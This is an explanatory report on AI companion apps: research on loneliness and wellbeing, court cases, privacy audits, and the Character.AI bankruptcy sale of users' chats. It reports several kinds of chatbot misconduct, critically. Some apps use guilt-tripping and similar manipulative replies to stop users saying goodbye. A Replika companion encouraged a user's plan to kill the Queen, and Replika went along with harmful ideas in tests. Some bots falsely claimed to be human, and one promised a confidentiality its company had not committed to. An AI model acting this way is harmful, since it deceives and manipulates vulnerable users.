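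The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots because they have more to confide and fewer people to listen. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the researchers found no sign that this made up for the lower wellbeing that goes with a small social circle.

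In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then followed Character.AI users for about a year. Those who kept up intense use, companionship or self-disclosure tended to report lower wellbeing at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link. But the estimated effects were tiny, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned. The researchers measured in-person time only at the end, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or whether people who had already withdrawn turned to chatbots.

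Both could be true. In another longitudinal study, quoted by PsyPost, Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots for companionship, which may then make them lonelier. They call their analysis exploratory. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company, though he cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral.

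### How apps discourage goodbyes

A company that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to make leaving difficult. Rauh and colleagues found many interface designs that serve companies at users' expense, but companion apps can also do this through the conversation itself. *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, a 2025 audit by De Freitas and two colleagues, examined how major companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. De Freitas's review of the audit says in one place that all five apps used emotionally manipulative replies, and in another that five of six did.

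One reply appealed to the user's guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, the character grabbed the user's wrist to stop them leaving. Other replies used the fear of missing out. The researchers found that such tactics significantly increased engagement among people from the general population. This shows that the replies can keep people in a conversation, but it doesn't show that they create lasting dependence.

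De Freitas suggests that these replies exploit people's urge to look after others. A user may return to a chatbot for comfort, but may also stay because the character seems hurt or lonely and leaving would feel like abandoning it. He predicts that the tactic will work better on people who are already attached, but this has not been tested. If he is right, companies already use a milder form of the manipulation that Caltrider feared from bad actors.

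### When Replika changed

In 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, and many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and did the same for OpenAI's later switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health and complained more often that their companion's personality had disappeared.

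The timing makes it likely that the change caused the shift in the posts. The posts don't show how the average user felt, because people who post on Reddit about a companion are probably more attached than most. Researchers also can't diagnose anyone from a post. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests they saw the loss more as a bereavement than as a product getting worse.

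People also become attached to general-purpose chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. ChatGPT was a major topic, and many members had started using a chatbot for practical tasks and become attached unintentionally. Members described less loneliness and constant support, but also dependence on the chatbot and grief after updates. More reported an overall benefit than harm, as one would expect in a supportive community's most popular posts.

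### Deaths and violence

The most serious claims about chatbots concern individual cases, in which cause is very hard to establish. In 2024, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had led her teenage son to kill himself. He had used the app extensively before his death, but that does not prove the app caused it. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, so no court decided whether it did.

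In 2023, a London court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for entering the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. The court heard that he had told his Replika companion about his plan and that it had encouraged him. The messages show that the app failed to discourage him, but he was also seriously mentally ill and might have acted without it.

### Relief, lasting benefit and treatment

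Companies' wellbeing claims can mean three different things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. There is good evidence for short-term relief, since experiments have found that a friendly chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. EVA AI's promise to "improve your mood" is close to that finding, but the experiments did not test EVA AI's own chatbot.

The evidence for lasting benefit is weak. Flourish produced small gains over six weeks, but it encourages users to spend time with other people, and trials of more ordinary chatbot companionship found no comparable benefit after two to four weeks. A longer trial of Replika itself, with a comparison group, would be needed to support its claim to improve "mental well-being". The evidence that companion apps create dependence is also incomplete. Warm, relationship-seeking chatbots can increase attachment, but nobody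 has shown that most users of companion apps become dependent or lonelier because of them.

The idea that companion apps treat mental illness has the least support. Even Flourish had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, though its users were not patients and the trial was not designed as treatment. De Freitas's review cites a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 30 of whom said unprompted that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Those accounts deserve serious attention, but without a comparison group they can't show how often Replika helps or harms suicidal users.

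In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had an AI model play nine people with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders, or with violent misogynistic views, and talk to Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode. An AI classifier judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful, often because the app went along with dangerous ideas instead of challenging them. The researchers chose high-risk situations, so ordinary users would probably see a lower rate. But a treatment would have to help people in such situations, and a companion that almost never expresses disapproval is poorly suited to them.

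## What happens to users' confidences, and what do companies reveal about their AI?

A basic rule of data protection is that a company should collect only the personal data its service needs. By this rule, a flashlight app should not collect its user's location. The rule is harder to apply to a companion app, which works better the more information it has about its user. "The more they know, the better they can talk to you," Caltrider told TechNewsWorld. Her team usually objected when a product collected more than it needed, but in their article for the Mozilla Foundation they asked how anyone could measure "too much" when taking intimate data is the service.

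CrushOn.AI's maker, for instance, wrote in its privacy policy that it may collect "sexual health information" and details of prescribed medication and gender-affirming care. The company could fairly reply that a chatbot can't answer a message about medication without receiving it, and that a company should be honest about this in its policy. But the company doesn't have to store the message for years, train a model on it or tell advertisers about the person who wrote it. So the rule does little to limit what companion apps collect, but it could limit what companies keep and reuse.

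### Less protection than with a therapist

An app that promises to help with mental health gives people a reason to mention a diagnosis or a suicidal thought. A therapist has a professional duty to keep such disclosures confidential, and licensed practices in the US must also follow HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of patient data. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, explain that most mental health apps fall outside HIPAA because they aren't run by organisations the law covers. Romantic AI's maker told users that only a doctor, therapist or other specialist could provide care. Those professionals must also keep what their patients tell them confidential.

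No comprehensive federal privacy law fills this gap. The FTC can act against companies that break their promises, but by then the data has usually been shared. In 2023, it took action against BetterHelp, an online service that matches people with licensed therapists, for sharing mental health data with Facebook, Snapchat and others after promising confidentiality. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. Companion app users' protection under federal law therefore depends heavily on what the company has promised them.

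Many users may not know that rules like HIPAA's don't protect what they type. Georgiou and colleagues cite interviews with 21 people who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, in which participants believed these rules applied. Caltrider's team also warned that there is no "spousal privilege" with an AI partner. The companies, like most others, say they can give users' information to the police without a court order.

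### What the team found in 2024

The team reviewed eleven apps and published most of its privacy results as percentages, which are given here as counts. Ten apps either failed the security standards or provided too little information for the reviewers to tell. Eight of the companies had published nothing about how they manage security vulnerabilities, and seven had published nothing clear about encryption. Some of them may have had decent security without describing it. The finding that five apps accepted weak passwords is firmer because the reviewers could test it. Genesia AI was the only app they could confirm met the standards, though they found some conflicting information about it.

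Every app except EVA AI, ten in all, might share or sell personal data. This figure combines companies that said they sold data, companies that shared it for purposes such as targeted advertising, and companies whose policies were too vague to rule either out.

Six of the eleven apps did not clearly give all users the right to delete their data. Even when a company offers deletion, it may not count conversations as the user's data. Romantic AI's maker, for instance, said that "communication via the chatbot belongs to software". The statement is unclear, but it could mean that the company would not erase a user's chats on request.

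### Replika's promises

Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) examines one app's privacy policy in detail. Luka, Replika's maker, recorded the messages, photos and videos that people shared with their companion. Its policy listed things they might mention, including their health, sexual orientation, religious and political views, and trade union membership. The list closely follows the categories that EU law treats as especially sensitive. Luka took any mention of these as consent to use the information for the purposes in the policy.

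The reviewers welcomed Luka's promise not to use the content of conversations for marketing or advertising. But they also found that Luka allowed itself to use chats for purposes such as "developing [its] business and marketing strategies". The two statements might be compatible if Luka studied chats in bulk to decide which customers to pursue, without targeting ads at individuals based on what they had said, though few users who read the promise would expect this.

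The promise also covered only what people said. Luka shared website visitors' IP addresses, advertising IDs and clicks with advertising companies, and acknowledged that the law might count this as a sale. The fact that someone uses a companion app can itself be revealing. Georgiou and colleagues explain that an advertising ID is the same across every app on a phone, so an advertising network can link a person's use of a mental health app to their shopping without reading anything they wrote.

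The 2024 policy did not specify whether Luka trained its AI models on chats. Elsewhere, Luka said it couldn't use end-to-end encryption, which would hide messages from the company, because "plain text messages must be available to train your personal AI". This suggests some form of training, although "your personal AI" might refer only to adapting the chatbot to one user. The reviewers wanted Luka to get explicit consent before training on sensitive chats.

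According to Georgiou and colleagues, Luka had since updated its policy by July 2026 to rule out using chats to train other companies' models and to disclose that it trains its own safety algorithms on anonymised portions of messages. This is an improvement, although the Mozilla reviewers had warned that it can be fairly easy to identify people from anonymised data.

Basic security was poor too. The reviewers opened an account with the password "11111111", and users could not delete part of their chat history without deleting the whole account. Anyone who guessed such a password might therefore find everything the user had told their companion.

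### How to read the tracker counts

The team reported an average of 2,663 trackers per minute. Most of this came from Romantic AI, where they detected 24,354 in one minute of use. If the average covers all eleven apps, the other ten averaged about 494. The team acknowledged that Romantic AI had pushed the average "way, way up", but 2,663 is still a poor description of a typical app in the review.

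EVA AI had the second-highest tracker count, 955 in the first minute, yet it was the only app the reviewers did not mark down for how it used data. So the count isn't a reliable guide to which companies sell data or share it for advertising. For Replika, the reviewers counted 210 trackers over five minutes, an average of 42 a minute, so the total can't be fairly compared with the one-minute counts without adjusting for time.

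Mozilla's figure of 24,354 for Romantic AI probably counts repeated transmissions of data, many of them to the same recipients. The app was almost certainly not sending data to that many companies, since the list Georgiou and colleagues used to search apps for trackers had only 432 known ones. Mozilla's figure suggests that the app was sending data constantly, but not how many companies received it or how sensitive it was.

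### What the companies left unexplained

The team also asked where a chatbot's personality comes from, what data its maker trained it on, and whether it has protections against harmful replies and they work. They also asked whether users could keep their conversations out of training. They found very few answers. Only Genesia AI offered an opt-out from training, which the Mozilla Foundation took as evidence that other companies could do the same.

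Test results showing how often a chatbot encourages self-harm could help users decide whether to use it, whereas a list of training data would mean little to most people. Companies could publish such results without revealing how they build their models. Users would also benefit from control over the AI itself. Replika's users could choose how their companion looked and what stage the relationship had reached, but the reviewers found no details of any controls over the AI.

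Caltrider thought this secrecy was dangerous because users trust the chatbots. She told TechNewsWorld that an "evil person" could carry out "manipulation on steroids" by having a chatbot befriend someone vulnerable. She did not say she had seen a company manipulate users this way, but outsiders would struggle to notice if one did, since they can't see how the operator has instructed or trained the chatbot.

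Some chatbots don't even reliably reveal that they are AI. A technology law scholar at the University of Leicester published answers that companion chatbots gave in November 2026 when asked whether they were human (Phillips, *The Ticker Tape*). One on Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood". Characters on Character.AI and Kindroid also said they were human, and one on Nomi said it definitely thought so. Pi and another Nastia chatbot said they were not. Several of the characters were playing a role, such as Oscar Wilde or a time traveller, but a person who asks this question may no longer be role-playing. There were too few chats to tell how common these answers are.

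### Italy's fine and a newer audit

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It had found that the app lacked age verification and gave children replies that were "absolutely inappropriate to their age". In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. Georgiou and colleagues report that the authority found Luka's privacy notices and age checks inadequate. The fine supports part of the 2024 review's complaint about disclosure, but only for Replika, not the other ten apps.

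More recently, in July and August 2026, Georgiou and colleagues examined what 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching do with data. The apps included Replika and Talkie from Mozilla's list. The researchers searched each app's code for tracker kits, ready-made software that developers build into their apps, and recorded which outside services 20 of the apps contacted during use. They then compared the results with the privacy policies.

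All but one of the apps contained at least one tracker that its policy did not name. Talkie contained 21 and Replika six, and neither app's policy named any of them. While running, Replika contacted Facebook and the marketing service AppsFlyer, both of which Mozilla had detected in 2024. These figures count distinct tracker kits, so they can't show whether Replika now sends more or less data than when Mozilla counted 210.

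The researchers found that 42% of the connections they observed between apps and tracking services were for advertising or measuring its results. Most of the others were for purposes such as analysing use and reporting crashes. The researchers could usually see which services an app contacted but not what it sent, so they did not show that advertisers received anyone's conversations. They also caution that developers may have added tracker kits or copied standard policy wording without checking, and that the gaps are not evidence of deliberate misconduct.

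Companies were also vague about who processes users' words. Fourteen of the 25 policies mentioned sending data to outside AI providers, but only five named a provider. Replika's policy used general terms. Talkie's did not mention outside AI processing, even though the app is mainly a chatbot. Its maker may run its own model, or the policy may be incomplete.

The coaching app Rocky sent the text of each coaching message to an Amazon text-to-speech service, but its policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. The app also contained a permanent access key to Amazon's cloud, which the researchers reported to the developer.

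Another group had walked through 30 companion apps chosen from a sample of 489. Georgiou and colleagues credit the group with identifying privacy risks, but note that it did not inspect the apps' code or network traffic. A walk-through can show what an app asks of its users, but it can easily miss an undisclosed tracker.

### What companies must disclose

Failing to name a tracker isn't automatically illegal. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to disclose the categories of third parties that receive personal information, but not to name each one, so a company could comply by describing its advertising partners accurately enough. Georgiou and colleagues doubt that a phrase like "service providers" is meaningful when it covers Facebook and a long list of other companies.

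The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is somewhat stricter. A company that collects personal data must tell people who will receive it, or at least which categories of recipient will. Under official guidelines, companies should generally name the recipients, and those that give only categories should make them as specific as possible. Naming none of 21 trackers is therefore much harder to defend in the EU than in California. Both laws let people request deletion, but if a company has already trained a model on someone's messages, it can't reliably remove them from the model without costly retraining.

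Better disclosure need not be difficult. After Georgiou and colleagues contacted the developers in November 2026, Hapday, a wellness app, updated its policy within days to name its analytics services and AI providers and explain what each might receive. But these rules about recipients don't address the Mozilla team's questions about safeguards, because a user could know every company that handles their messages without knowing what the chatbot will say if they become suicidal.

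### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also lose control of users' confidences through bankruptcy. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million registered to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes with characters posing as therapists. The records also included IP addresses and risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users.

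Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they pointed to a line in the privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They said the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data.

The Justice Department's bankruptcy office had called the policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office's court filing quotes the chatbot describing itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promising not to share anything without the user's permission. A user who asked the chatbot about privacy instead of reading the policy would have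 received a clear promise that the company had not committed to keeping.

On 2 December, the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that this was a sale to a "data buyer". It said users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

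The company's defence has some merit. Many users would be upset to lose their characters, and a buyer that runs the service is less worrying than one that only wants the records. Excluding minors also answers one of the states' main objections, at least for children who gave their real age. The company said the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but did not specify in its announcement whether the contract enforces them. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a way to get out of "all your privacy obligations free of charge". The court could still prove her wrong by attaching conditions to the sale.

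### Safeguards that would make confiding safer

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told TechNewsWorld that romance chatbots could be "a great tool for people exploring their sexuality", because people could try out conversations that would embarrass them with another person. He thought this would work only with extremely strong privacy policies. In his view, companies should not train AI on private chats, show them to human evaluators or sell anything deduced from the chats. They should also let users truly delete chats, and offer automatic deletion after a set time.

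Mozilla addressed its advice mostly to users. It recommended using strong passwords, opting out of training where possible, limiting the app's access to location, photos, camera and microphone, and asking the company to delete personal data after leaving the service. Above all, it told people not to say anything to an AI friend that they wouldn't want a cousin or colleague to read. This is sensible, but someone who followed it strictly could hardly use a companion app for the intimacy it advertises. Hoffman-Andrews's proposals would let people confide in a chatbot with less risk, because they put the burden on the company.

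Automatic deletion makes an app a worse companion because it loses last month's conversations. Companies could reduce this problem by letting users choose which memories to keep and deleting the full transcripts. If Character.AI had done this, it would have had far fewer conversations to sell.
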